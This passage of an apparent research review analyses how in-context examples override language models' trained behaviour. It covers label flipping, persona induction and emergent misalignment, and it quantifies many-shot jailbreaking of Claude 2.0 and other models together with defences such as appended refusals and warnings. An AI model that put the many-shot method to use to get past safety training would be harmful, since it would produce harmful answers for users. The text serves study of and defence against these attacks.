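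A model fine-tuned to adopt the persona only when the marker was present gave a less clear result. Marked examples of normal assistant behaviour reduced how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while unmarked ones raised the rate to 72%. An average with positive weights could explain the unmarked examples having no effect, but not an increase. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the 12-point rise could be due to chance.

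### Role-play

These persona shifts may be role-play. A model given a series of facts about one person may infer that the user wants it to impersonate that person. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that models are sometimes aware of imitating someone.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then induced 15 historical personas and applied the probe to claims that each person would have believed but that are now known to be false. For Darwin, one such claim was that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. With 32 biographical examples, the probe scored these claims somewhat closer to true than other false claims from the same period, but still close to other falsehoods.

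Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment had a larger effect. On a probe scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, it raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B, while ordinary fine-tuning on a persona raised that persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims, compared with 14% for the persona models. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than to whether the model takes it to be true.

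Role-play still counts as override, because override is defined by the probability of a behaviour and not by what the model represents as true. The objection matters more for choosing between the accounts. If a model infers from the examples as a group that its task is to impersonate someone, it is doing what the Bayesian and task-vector accounts describe. It would then matter more that the examples resemble each other, or fit one person, than that they resemble the request.

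### A kernel that can fit anything

Defenders of the kernel view can reply to all of these results that attention compares learned queries and keys, not words or topics, so two inputs that look unrelated to a person can be close together for the model. Harmful requests, for example, may be close together because safety training taught the model to group them. A text's role and the markers around it can also affect its key. Han and colleagues' work on GPT-J gives this reply some support, since the attention heads that best reconstructed the model's answers tended to compare inputs by the model's own predictions.

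Such a kernel can fit almost any result if we infer the similarity weight from that result, but the weight then only restates it. For example, if a model switches after 50 examples on one topic and 500 on another, we can set κ in the override formula to 1 for the first topic and 0.1 for the second. If the results had been reversed, we could have swapped the two values.

Even if the kernel can be chosen freely, the estimate must lie between the lowest and highest values being averaged, as long as the weights are positive and each example's value is fixed in advance. Llama fell below its baseline after 64 examples of compliance, which violates that limit. The kernel view becomes impossible to refute only if its defenders can also choose each example's value afterwards, and so count a helpful answer as a refusal whenever that fits the data.

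There are many ways to measure similarity inside the model, so researchers are still free to choose among them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, come closest to choosing the measure in advance, though mainly for fine-tuning. Before training a model on harmful data, they recorded its activations on that data and on 822 test prompts, then calculated how far each prompt's activations were from the training data's average. After training, the prompts closest to the data tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows.

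That is good evidence that similarity shapes how fine-tuning generalises, with some qualifications. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after training, although many other layers gave similar results. They also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise and makes correlations stronger. For one Gemma model, the correlation changed sign when they measured the straight-line distance between activations instead of the angle. Distance also hardly predicted the effect of paraphrasing a prompt or adding a few random tokens to it.

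Other work links misalignment from fine-tuning to similarity. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that misalignment that seems to have disappeared can return when a request contains cues from the training data.

Li and colleagues found no such pattern for examples in a prompt. With eight examples of harmful answers, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to +0.77 across four models and averaged +0.43, so more distant prompts tended to get more harmful answers. However, they appear to have still measured distance from the fine-tuning data rather than from the eight examples. If so, the result is not evidence against a kernel, which makes no prediction about that distance.

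### Fixing the kernel before measuring override

In a fair test, researchers would choose the similarity measure before measuring override. They could use a harmless conflict, such as examples that answer English questions in French. Every example would then support the same behaviour, so disagreements about which behaviour an example supports couldn't affect the result.

1. Choose how to measure similarity, including the layer and the type of distance, using ordinary tasks in which the examples agree with the training. Then calculate κ for every pair of example and request and publish the values.
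2. Find how many examples about law make the model answer legal questions in French.
3. Find how many examples about cooking have the same effect on the same legal questions. Use random orders, and add unrelated text so that all prompts have the same length.
4. Repeat the comparison with cooking questions, to check whether some examples are simply more effective on every request.

The comparison in steps 2 and 3 doesn't require an estimate of the prior weight. Both use the same requests, so *c* and *p*₀ are the same and cancel when we divide one number of examples by the other:

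*n*\*(cooking) / *n*\*(law) = κ(law) / κ(cooking)

The log-odds version gives the same ratio if the model switches at all. Suppose that eight legal examples are just enough to make the model switch on legal questions, and that the published kernel gives cooking examples a quarter of the weight of legal ones on those questions. The kernel then predicts a switch at 32 cooking examples, while a task vector for "answer in French" predicts one at about eight. Four legal and 16 cooking examples have the same total weight as eight legal ones, so the kernel predicts that this mixture should also bring the model exactly to the switching point.

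There seems to be no published experiment that uses a numerical similarity measure, fixed in advance, to study a real conflict between examples and trained behaviour. Zou and colleagues fixed their measure in advance but tested only ordinary tasks. Dai and Patel studied a real conflict but sorted their examples into two categories instead of measuring numerically how closely each one resembled the request.

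## Whether the labels matter

A kernel estimate is a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, so wrong labels should shift it in proportion to their share of the weight. Such a shift can change a model's probabilities without changing its final answer. This mostly reconciles the prediction with some well-known experiments in which models gave nearly as many correct answers when the labels were random.

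### Flipping some of the labels

In this example, the new input is a glowing film review, and the kernel is so narrow that only other glowing reviews count. If 30% of those reviews are labelled NEG, the reversed answer gets 30% of the examples' weight. The table shows the probability of NEG both without a prior weight and with *c* = 50, *p*₀ = 0.001 and κ = 1. The last column gives the belief in the reversed rule under pure Bayes with two fixed rules, using γ = 0.138 as before.

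| Labels flipped | No prior weight | Prior, 20 examples | Prior, 100 examples | Prior, 1,000 examples | Pure Bayes, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | <0.001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 | >0.999 |

The prior weight pulls every estimate towards the trained answer, but the probability of the flipped label still rises in proportion to the share of labels flipped. With 100 examples, flipping another 20% of the labels always adds 0.13 to that probability. When 70% of the labels are flipped, it takes 125 examples to override the trained answer. When 50% are flipped, the kernel's probability climbs towards one half as examples are added but never passes it. Under pure Bayes, the evidence for the two rules cancels at 50%, and the model keeps its trained belief.

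Half-wrong labels should therefore distinguish the two accounts, but only if a study records probabilities. Under both accounts, POS is still the more probable answer at 30% and 50%, so the number of correct answers would change little.

Random labels add some noise to this. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 before seeing any examples, with a prior weight of 10. It then sees 16 equally weighted examples with random labels. Its average probability for the correct label falls to 0.67, but the correct label is still the most probable in 99% of prompts, because at least 13 of the 16 random labels would have to be wrong to change that.

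### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model in two ways, predicting the label from the input or the input from the label. Replacing the labels of 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by 0–5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Models lost more, 3–16 points in most cases, when unrelated text replaced the examples' inputs. Models that predicted the label from the input also lost 5–16 points when random English words replaced the labels. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, and that a model may not use the way inputs and labels are paired.

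A kernel with a prior also predicts the small loss from random labels, so that result doesn't show that models ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. The test with entirely wrong labels is harder to explain with a kernel. MetaICL, a model with extra training on prompts full of examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification in that test. Under the override formula, with a trained probability of 0.95 for the correct label, this is possible only if *c*/κ is above about 18. GPT-J, which had no such training, lost nearly 10 points in classification. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence because the answers differ from question to question, so a kernel has no recurring label to average.

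Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test, measuring probabilities. They used Falcon, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models on nine classification tasks and filled the prompt with as many examples as it could hold. Random labels lowered the log-likelihood of the correct answer in almost every case where the model could do the task at all. For LLaMA-2 70B on short film reviews, the log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the correct label was 40% lower than with true labels. The models also became less certain as random labels accumulated. A kernel predicts this, as does a Bayesian model that allows for every rate of reversal, but two-rule Bayes does not.

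Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect from the labels: it didn't measure probabilities, it stopped at 16 examples, only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and on some tasks the models were close to guessing anyway. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, checked the limit on examples by testing with more than 32. With random labels, the error rate started to rise after far fewer examples than with true labels.

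Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) ran the best test of proportionality in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave GPT-J 40 examples from each of 14 classification datasets. With every label wrong, its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. With half wrong, it was 12 points lower, close to the 14 that a proportional effect would give. With random labels, accuracy was 15 points lower, and random labels are wrong more than half the time because many of the datasets have three or more labels.

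This near-proportional result is still compatible with a Bayesian explanation, because the baseline is correct examples rather than an empty prompt. If correct examples help GPT-J, and examples with half their labels wrong cancel out, accuracy falls back to its level without examples, which could happen to be near the midpoint.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, varied the share of correct labels and the number of examples, from 4 to 32, in models with about a billion weights. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, more examples lowered accuracy. When three quarters were correct, more examples raised it in all but two models. Kernel estimation and two-rule Bayes are both consistent with the effect reversing somewhere around one half. The effect levelled off after about eight examples, which fits the kernel better, since its estimate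 approaches a fixed share while two-rule Bayes puts ever more probability on one rule.

### Flipped labels and model size

If every label is wrong in the same way, the examples define a new rule that a model could learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues concluded from their flipped-label tests that the ability to follow such a rule emerges as models get larger. Text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% on correct labels and 22.5% on flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so the actual drop was 84% of the drop expected from full reversal.

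The GPT-3 models, whose accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, are harder to explain with a kernel. With equal numbers of each label, a very wide kernel would make a model guess no matter what share of the labels was flipped, so it can't account for the decline in accuracy as that share rose. A narrower kernel can account for the decline, but then several models of different sizes would all have to be near their override point after the same number of examples. However, the scores are averages over six tasks, and a model that reversed its answers on some tasks but not others would also average near 50%.

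The same study replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Small models therefore seem to learn less from how inputs are paired with labels, even when the labels have no trained meaning to overcome. In the override formula, this means a smaller κ and not necessarily a larger *c*.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't respond to flipped labels. In their tests, even models with 7 billion weights learned to predict flipped labels better than chance on some tasks. Krishna Kumar concluded in a November 2025 study that small models could not follow flipped labels, but the study's figures for longer film reviews support Kossen and colleagues. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 93.4% with no examples to 37.0% with eight reversed ones, so it chose the reversed label 63% of the time. The longer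 prompt may explain part of that fall, since eight correct examples also lowered accuracy, to 76.0%.

Wang and colleagues also found that all their small models learned consistently flipped labels. But they measured improvement over having no examples. Without examples, a model that knows the true labels scores very low on flipped ones, so its score could improve a lot without the examples overriding its trained behaviour.

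Krishna Kumar's tasks with more than two labels show a different kind of failure. In one, news stories belong to four topics, and the examples shift every label to the next topic, so "world" becomes "sports" and so on. After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the shifted label 20.8%, and one of the other two labels 35.3%. An even split among the three wrong labels would have given each 18.7%, so the model barely favoured the shifted one.

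A wide kernel with a prior would produce this pattern, because examples from all four topics would pull the answer toward every label, weakening the trained answer without replacing it. Still, in Halawi and colleagues' tests with up to 40 examples, GPT-J chose the shifted label about twice as often as with none.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the paper usually cited for longer prompts, flipped the labels on financial news. Later papers disagree about what it found. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to follow flipped labels even with hundreds of examples. On the same task, Bigelow and colleagues found that the examples did override the trained behaviour, but that it took many more of them than on personality questions,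 a result consistent with both descriptions.

### Training on arbitrary symbols

Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to undo this with a different kind of fine-tuning. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. A model trained on such prompts can predict the right label only from how the examples pair inputs with labels. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

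They then tested the models on new datasets with four flipped examples per class. Here the score counts answers that follow the flipped rule, so a higher score means more override. It rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model. The tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models or better, so the tuning restored the ability to follow flipped labels that instruction tuning had removed. But on average their scores were still not significantly better than guessing.

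Symbol tuning could work by reducing the influence of the trained labels or by increasing the influence of the examples. Results from the smallest model give some support to the first explanation, because its accuracy on ordinary prompts with meaningful labels fell by 6 to 7 points. In the larger models that accuracy rose slightly, which suggests they kept their knowledge of the labels and made better use of the examples.

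In the override formula, this would raise κ for every example. The formula can describe that change but doesn't explain why training on "foo" and "bar" should affect labels like "positive" and "negative". The task-vector account explains the effect more naturally, if the training improved the model's ability to build an instruction from examples. A Bayesian would say the training made unusual labellings more probable in the prior.

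### A plateau in certainty

Kossen and colleagues found that the models they tested learned flipped labels better than chance but remained much less certain of them than of ordinary labels. They measured certainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model is sure of one label and highest when it gives all labels the same probability (0.69 for two labels). For LLaMA-2 7B on short film reviews, entropy at the maximum prompt length was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with normal ones. For LLaMA-2 70B, the gap was only 0.17. On news topics, however, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 1.00.

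Kossen and colleagues concluded from the flattened curves that more examples would probably not close the gap, and that these models cannot fully overcome their pretraining. Overriding a trained behaviour is a weaker standard than fully overcoming pretraining, and a probability of 0.7 for the flipped label already meets it.

If the curves are really flat, averaging probabilities can't explain them. With *c* = 20 and κ = 1, the override formula gives the flipped label a probability of 0.71 after 50 examples and 0.83 after 100, which would lower the entropy from 0.60 to 0.45. A slow approach to certainty can look like a plateau, but a drop of this size should be visible.

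We could try to save the kernel account by letting the kernel give some weight to the opposite class. If harsh reviews had a quarter of the weight of glowing ones, the estimate for a glowing review would level off at 0.8 in a balanced prompt. The same limit would apply to correct labels, so the two curves should converge, but Kossen and colleagues found that they stayed apart.

The log-odds version, in which examples can add at most *s* to the trained log-odds, explains the gap better. If *s* = 3 and training favours the normal label by 2, the curves would level off at the values in the table.

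| Labels in the prompt | Trained log-odds | Limit with examples | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Arbitrary (A and B) | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Flipped | −2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The order matches the experiment, in which the models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones. The gap of 0.54 between normal and flipped labels is also close to the measured 0.52, but since both parameters are free, we could have matched almost any gap. With *s* below 2, the same formula would keep the flipped label below one half however many examples were added. The GPT-3 models might be such a case, though 16 examples per class are too few to tell a permanent limit from a slow start.

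### Identical and nonsense labels

If every example in a prompt has the same label, a kernel estimate based only on those examples predicts that label for any query. Liu gave each of six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then asked about a description of a dog. Accuracy fell to 0–12%, compared with 51–86% when the examples had balanced labels. A kernel with a weak prior predicts this drop, and so does a Bayesian model that includes the rule "always answer cat" among its hypotheses.

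The results with mixed labels show that some examples can have much more weight than others. When seven of the eight examples had the label "cat" and one had "dog", Qwen3-8B answered "dog" 42% of the time. With equal weights, the "dog" example would have only an eighth of the total. In a related test, a single correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. The 42% could therefore be an average over prompts in which the "dog" example happened to be early or late.

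Liu also labelled the examples with a mixture of five words, such as "foo" and "vex". Models gave these words 42–67% of the probability together, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, which predicts that the model should return to meaningful answers because such labels fit no coherent task. But a Bayesian prior could easily include tasks in which the labels are arbitrary codes.

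The probability of "dog" may also have been low because the nonsense labels failed to raise it, not because they suppressed it. In Liu's similar test with four animals, models that saw no examples gave the correct animal a probability of at most 0.002. It was still the most probable of the four names 80–95% of the time, but the models had no indication that they should reply with a single animal name.

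The four-animal test also included random labels. Qwen3-8B's average probability for the correct animal was 0.82 with balanced, correct labels and 0.31 with random ones. A kernel without a prior would settle at 0.25.

### Where false examples take effect

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the models wrong labels start to matter. This method converts the internal state after any layer into an answer, as though that layer were the final one. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar answers until about layer 13 or 14 on almost all datasets. After that, accuracy with incorrect labels declined. On all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 gave a better result than running the whole model.

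They then removed parts of the later layers and averaged the results over the 14 datasets.

| GPT-J, parts removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Layers that process each position separately | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention accounts for nearly all of the recovery, so the wrong labels must affect the answer partly through heads that attend to the examples. Halawi and colleagues searched for heads that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the request, and called them false induction heads. They picked the top five using an artificial task about plants, sports and animals. Disabling them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% on the other datasets, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the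 labels were correct. Disabling five random heads had hardly any effect.

These heads compare the request with the examples, give more weight to similar ones and make those examples' labels more probable, as the kernel account requires. Han and colleagues' work on the same model had left open whether such heads produce the answer or only reflect it. Halawi and colleagues addressed this by using wrong labels and disabling heads. Their results are the best causal evidence in this literature that a language model averages labels by similarity.

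Even so, the five heads explain well under half of the effect. Removing all attention after layer 16 still leaves a gap of 17 points, so much of the labels' influence has reached the request by then. The heads also mattered less when only half the labels were wrong, and setting their outputs to zero then closed 15% of the gap. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a model in other ways too, so these percentages are rough estimates.

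The order of events fits the hidden-vector model behind the log-odds formula. The middle layers contain an answer based on trained knowledge, and later attention adds a contribution from the examples. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", this earlier answer was no better than chance, as expected if it depends on the meaning of the trained labels.

Liu found a similar sequence in Llama-3.2-1B. With identical labels, logit-lens accuracy was nearly 100% around layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model can't be Bayesian, since Bayesian inference would not involve computing the correct answer and then discarding it. But the Bayesian account only concerns the final probabilities. A model that follows a reversed rule must also identify a review as positive before it can answer NEG. Accuracy also fell to 49% in the upper layers when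 the labels were balanced and correct, so misleading examples don't explain all of the loss.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Lin and Lee's Bayesian theory helps explain why wrong labels can improve accuracy at first and harm it later. In this theory, the pretraining tasks form several groups, each centred on a typical task. Every task is a linear function with a slope *w*, and the model has to predict *y* = *wx*. In-context examples change how probable each group is, which lets the model retrieve a known task. They also move each group's centre towards the function the examples show, which lets the model learn a new task.

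With one input dimension and inputs of magnitude 1, the centre of a group moves from *w*₀ to

*w*ₙ = ( *c* *w*₀ + *n* *w*\* ) / ( *c* + *n* ), with *c* = σ_y² / σ_w²

where *w*\* is the slope in the examples, σ_y² the noise that the model expects in the answers and σ_w² the variance of the slopes within a group. This is the override formula with κ = 1, applied to slopes instead of probabilities. It also says where the prior weight comes from: *c* is large when answers are usually noisy or when the tasks in a group are nearly identical. Retrieval, by contrast, follows the exponential updating of pure Bayes and usually happens first.

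Lin and Lee tested GPT-4 on sums whose answers followed a consistently altered addition rule. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers matched ordinary addition and how often they matched the altered rule. The last two columns give calculated curves for the altered rule. The override formula uses *c*/κ = 6.1 to match the result at four examples, and pure Bayes matches the results at one and four examples.

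| Examples | Ordinary addition | Altered rule | Override formula | Pure Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 57% | 99% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 72% | >99% |

One or two examples with wrong answers made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition, presumably because they showed that the task was to add. With more examples, it switched to the altered rule. Between two and four examples, the log-odds of that rule rose by 2.7, far more than the 0.69 per doubling that the override formula allows. Pure Bayesian updating fits the early part of the curve but predicts near-certainty at eight examples, and GPT-4 had not reached that level at 16.

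A kernel over answers also has a more basic problem with this task, because the answer to a new sum often doesn't appear in the prompt and the model has to infer the rule and apply it. The Bayesian and task-vector accounts both allow this. With film reviews, by contrast, the same two labels recur, so a model can follow a reversed rule by copying the labels of similar reviews. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they use different tasks, with models copying labels when that is enough and inferring a rule otherwise.

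### From labels to refusals

Label flipping is a convenient substitute for tests of safety training because the answers are short and harmless. But it reverses a mapping the model has already learned, so the model has to learn from the examples which label now goes with which input. Refusal is a trained choice between two responses the model can already give, so examples of compliance don't need to supply a new mapping. In Lin and Lee's terms, the model only has to retrieve a behaviour it has already learned.

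In many-shot studies of refusal, every example in the prompt shows the same kind of response. In this respect, the prompts are closer to Liu's prompts with identical labels than to reversed film reviews, where the kernel averages POS and NEG examples that pull the estimate in opposite directions. All else being equal, getting a model to comply should take fewer examples than getting it to reverse labels.

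The trained preferences in the two kinds of test have different sources. A label's meaning comes mostly from pretraining and applies to all inputs, whereas safety training acts mainly on unsafe requests, and developers can make it as strong as they choose. LLaMA-3.1-8B began to favour reversed labels after four to eight reviews, while Claude 2.0 needed about 128 examples to comply with half of the requests involving deception. These are different models, so the comparison shows only that we can't use a value of *c* from one kind of test in the other.

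It is also unclear whether the plateau applies to safety behaviour. Kossen and colleagues did not test models trained with human feedback, and their conclusion that pretraining has a permanent effect concerns the meanings of labels. They suggest that an alignment method based on instructions in the prompt might fail to overcome preferences from pretraining, and that later text from a user could easily undo its effects. If training permanently limited how far examples could override refusals, compliance would level off however many examples a prompt contained, but the rates measured for Claude 2.0 were still rising at the longest prompts.

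## Order, warnings and refusal examples

The override formula's result doesn't depend on the order of the examples or on any other text in the prompt. If a prompt contains many examples of unwanted behaviour, the formula therefore predicts that adding a few examples of the trained behaviour will help slightly and that adding a written warning won't help at all.

### Twenty refusals or a warning

*Many Shot Jailbreaking* tests both defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful requests and prompts with 8 to 205 examples of compliance. For the refusal defence, Anil and colleagues collected 20 of the model's own refusals of other harmful requests, checked them by hand and put them before the examples of compliance. For the warning, they added a paragraph at the start to tell the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless. They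 also added a sentence after the request to remind it to answer only if this didn't conflict with its principles.

With 205 examples and no defence, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of the requests. (The main text describes these as requests about deception, but the appendix says they came from every category. That would explain why the rate is below the 73% that the paper gives elsewhere for deception.)

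If the trained probability is close to zero and every example has κ = 1, the override formula gives 61% when *c* = 205 × 0.39 / 0.61 = 131. Each refusal then adds 1 to the weight of the trained behaviour, so 20 refusals should lower the rate to 205 / (131 + 205 + 20) = 58%.

| Added to the prompt | Measured | Override formula | Votes needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 61% (fitted) | – |
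| 20 refusals | 54% | 58% | 2.2 per refusal |
| Warning | 2% | 61% | About 9,900 |

The formula fits the refusal results well. With 256 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gap between 54% and 58% could be chance. But other rules would fit equally well. For example, if each refusal cancelled one example of compliance, 185 would remain. On the deception requests, the log-odds of compliance rose by about 1 with each doubling of the examples, and at that rate 185 examples would give 57%.

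The warning's effect is far outside the prediction. One fix is to give an instruction its own votes, as in the ideal predictor that Nguyen and colleagues use as a reference. That predictor gives a task description a share of *c*/(*c* + *n*) after *n* examples, where *c* is the description's strength. The strongest description in one of their comparisons has *c* = 36, so its share falls from 1 with no examples to 0.36 with 64. Adding 36 votes for the warning would lower Claude 2.0's rate only to 55%.

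The warning more plausibly changed how much the examples counted. Multiplying the weight of every example by 0.013 would produce the measured 2%, and so would lowering the examples' attention scores by 4.3 points. In the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, the warning would subtract 4.3 from the log-odds, as steering does. All three describe the result, but none predicts its size. That size is also uncertain, because 2% of 256 requests is only about five answers.

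The comparison also confounds the kind of text with its position. Up to 205 examples separated the refusals from the request, while part of the warning came directly after the request. Anil and colleagues did not test the two parts of the warning separately, and they left the warning's effect on harmless requests to future work.

### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a refusal in the position that Anil and colleagues had left out. Their defence, SafeEnd, follows the user's request with one example, which pairs a different harmful request with a refusal. The example is the same for every model and request, and the model's weights don't change.

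The table shows the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench after many examples of compliance. For comparison, it also shows the results when the researchers inserted ten refusals into the prompt, and the override formula's prediction for those ten.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | Predicted for ten | One refusal after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 53% | 4.2% |
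| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 35% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 4.2% |

The predictions assume 32 examples of compliance, the number the paper gives with these results. Elsewhere it reports that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 examples and that Qwen reached 39.5% only at 256. Using those counts would change the predictions to 58% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. The close match for GPT-4o and Gemini is weak evidence, because ten added refusals hardly change the estimate when compliance is rare. The measurements are also surprisingly regular. In eight tests on Llama, with several kinds of prompt and undefended rates from 60% to 96%, ten refusals always lowered the rate by 12% to 15% of its original value.

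A single refusal after the request lowered the rate much more than ten refusals elsewhere in the prompt. Chen and colleagues confirmed on Llama that its position caused the difference. The same refusal lowered the rate to 58.0% at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle of the examples and 4.2% at the end. If we treat the refusal as a vote, it had the weight of about 5 examples at the start, 25 in the middle and 710 at the end.

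The defence had few side effects. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, so the model was still answering the question that came before the appended example. It refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test set, compared with 9.0% without the defence. Qwen's refusal rate on another set of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

All four models ended up between 3.5% and 4.5%, although their undefended rates differed by a factor of six. Chen and colleagues used an automatic classifier to judge the answers, and they note that such classifiers make mistakes. If some of the remaining 4% are false alarms, the refusal may have been even more effective than it appears.

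### Refusals as training steps

Chen and colleagues arrived at this defence by treating examples as implicit fine-tuning. On their account, each example of compliance acts like a small training step that moves the model's representation of the request away from the region associated with harmful requests, and each example of refusal moves it back.

As evidence, the paper plots the internal states of Llama and Qwen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. With more examples, the states moved further from the cluster for harmful requests and closer to the cluster for harmless ones. A kernel average would also move this way, because each added example raises the examples' share of the total weight. The paper's own equation predicts this drift less well because it divides the sum of the steps by the number of examples, so 16 similar examples would move the state no further than one.

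They attribute the strength of a single refusal to safety training, which maps many different harmful requests to a small set of refusals. A refusal would then produce an unusually large and well-aimed step. But such a step should also help at the start of the prompt, where the refusal achieved little. They also say the refusal shifts the representation of the user's request. An example that comes after the request can't do that, because tokens can't attend to later text. Its effect must come when the model begins its answer.

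The fine-tuning account could explain part of the position effect in another way, because training steps are larger when the model gives an example a low probability. A refusal is likely at the start of a prompt but unlikely after 16 examples of compliance, so it should have more effect in the middle than at the start. However, it should be about as unlikely after 32 examples as after 16, which leaves most of the drop from 42.5% to 4.2% unexplained.

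### Order in ordinary tasks

Order also affects answers when nothing in the prompt conflicts with training. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. In most of the failures, the model gave nearly every review the same label.

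Lu and colleagues compared the six possible arrangements of labels and found no consistent ranking across models. One particular order gave 88.7% accuracy in one GPT-2 model and 51.6% in a smaller one. A kernel that favours recent examples could produce such failures, because two positive reviews at the end of the prompt would pull every answer towards POS, but the same arrangements should then fail in every model.

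Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

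Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared five random orders of the same examples, using up to 128 of them. On classification, order mattered little in long prompts. On reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked solutions, the differences between orders grew with the number of examples. If an example's weight fades at a fixed rate with distance in the prompt, the spread between orders should grow at first and then level off. Fading could therefore explain the reasoning results, but it would need to be much weaker in classification. Examples similar to the question also helped in classification but not in reasoning. Chung and colleagues suggest that similar questions can require different methods.

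Moving all the examples together can also change a model's answers. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models with the same five examples in one of four places in the prompt. The models usually did best when the examples came at the beginning. On question-answering tasks, putting the examples after the question changed more than 30% of the answers without making them more accurate. Some of these changes also moved the examples from the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, to the user's message, so the effect isn't always due to position alone.

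These results raise the possibility that SafeEnd may work partly because text after the request disturbs a model, whatever the text says. Chen and colleagues did not test a neutral example in that position. Their models' scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, which is evidence against a general disturbance, but the prompts in those tests didn't contain dozens of examples of compliance.

### Adding position to the kernel

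In most measurements of conflicting examples, later examples have more influence. In Dai and Patel's mixed prompts, for instance, the examples nearest the request had the most influence. The simplest way to include this in a kernel is to multiply an example's weight by a constant *r* < 1 for each step away from the end of the prompt.

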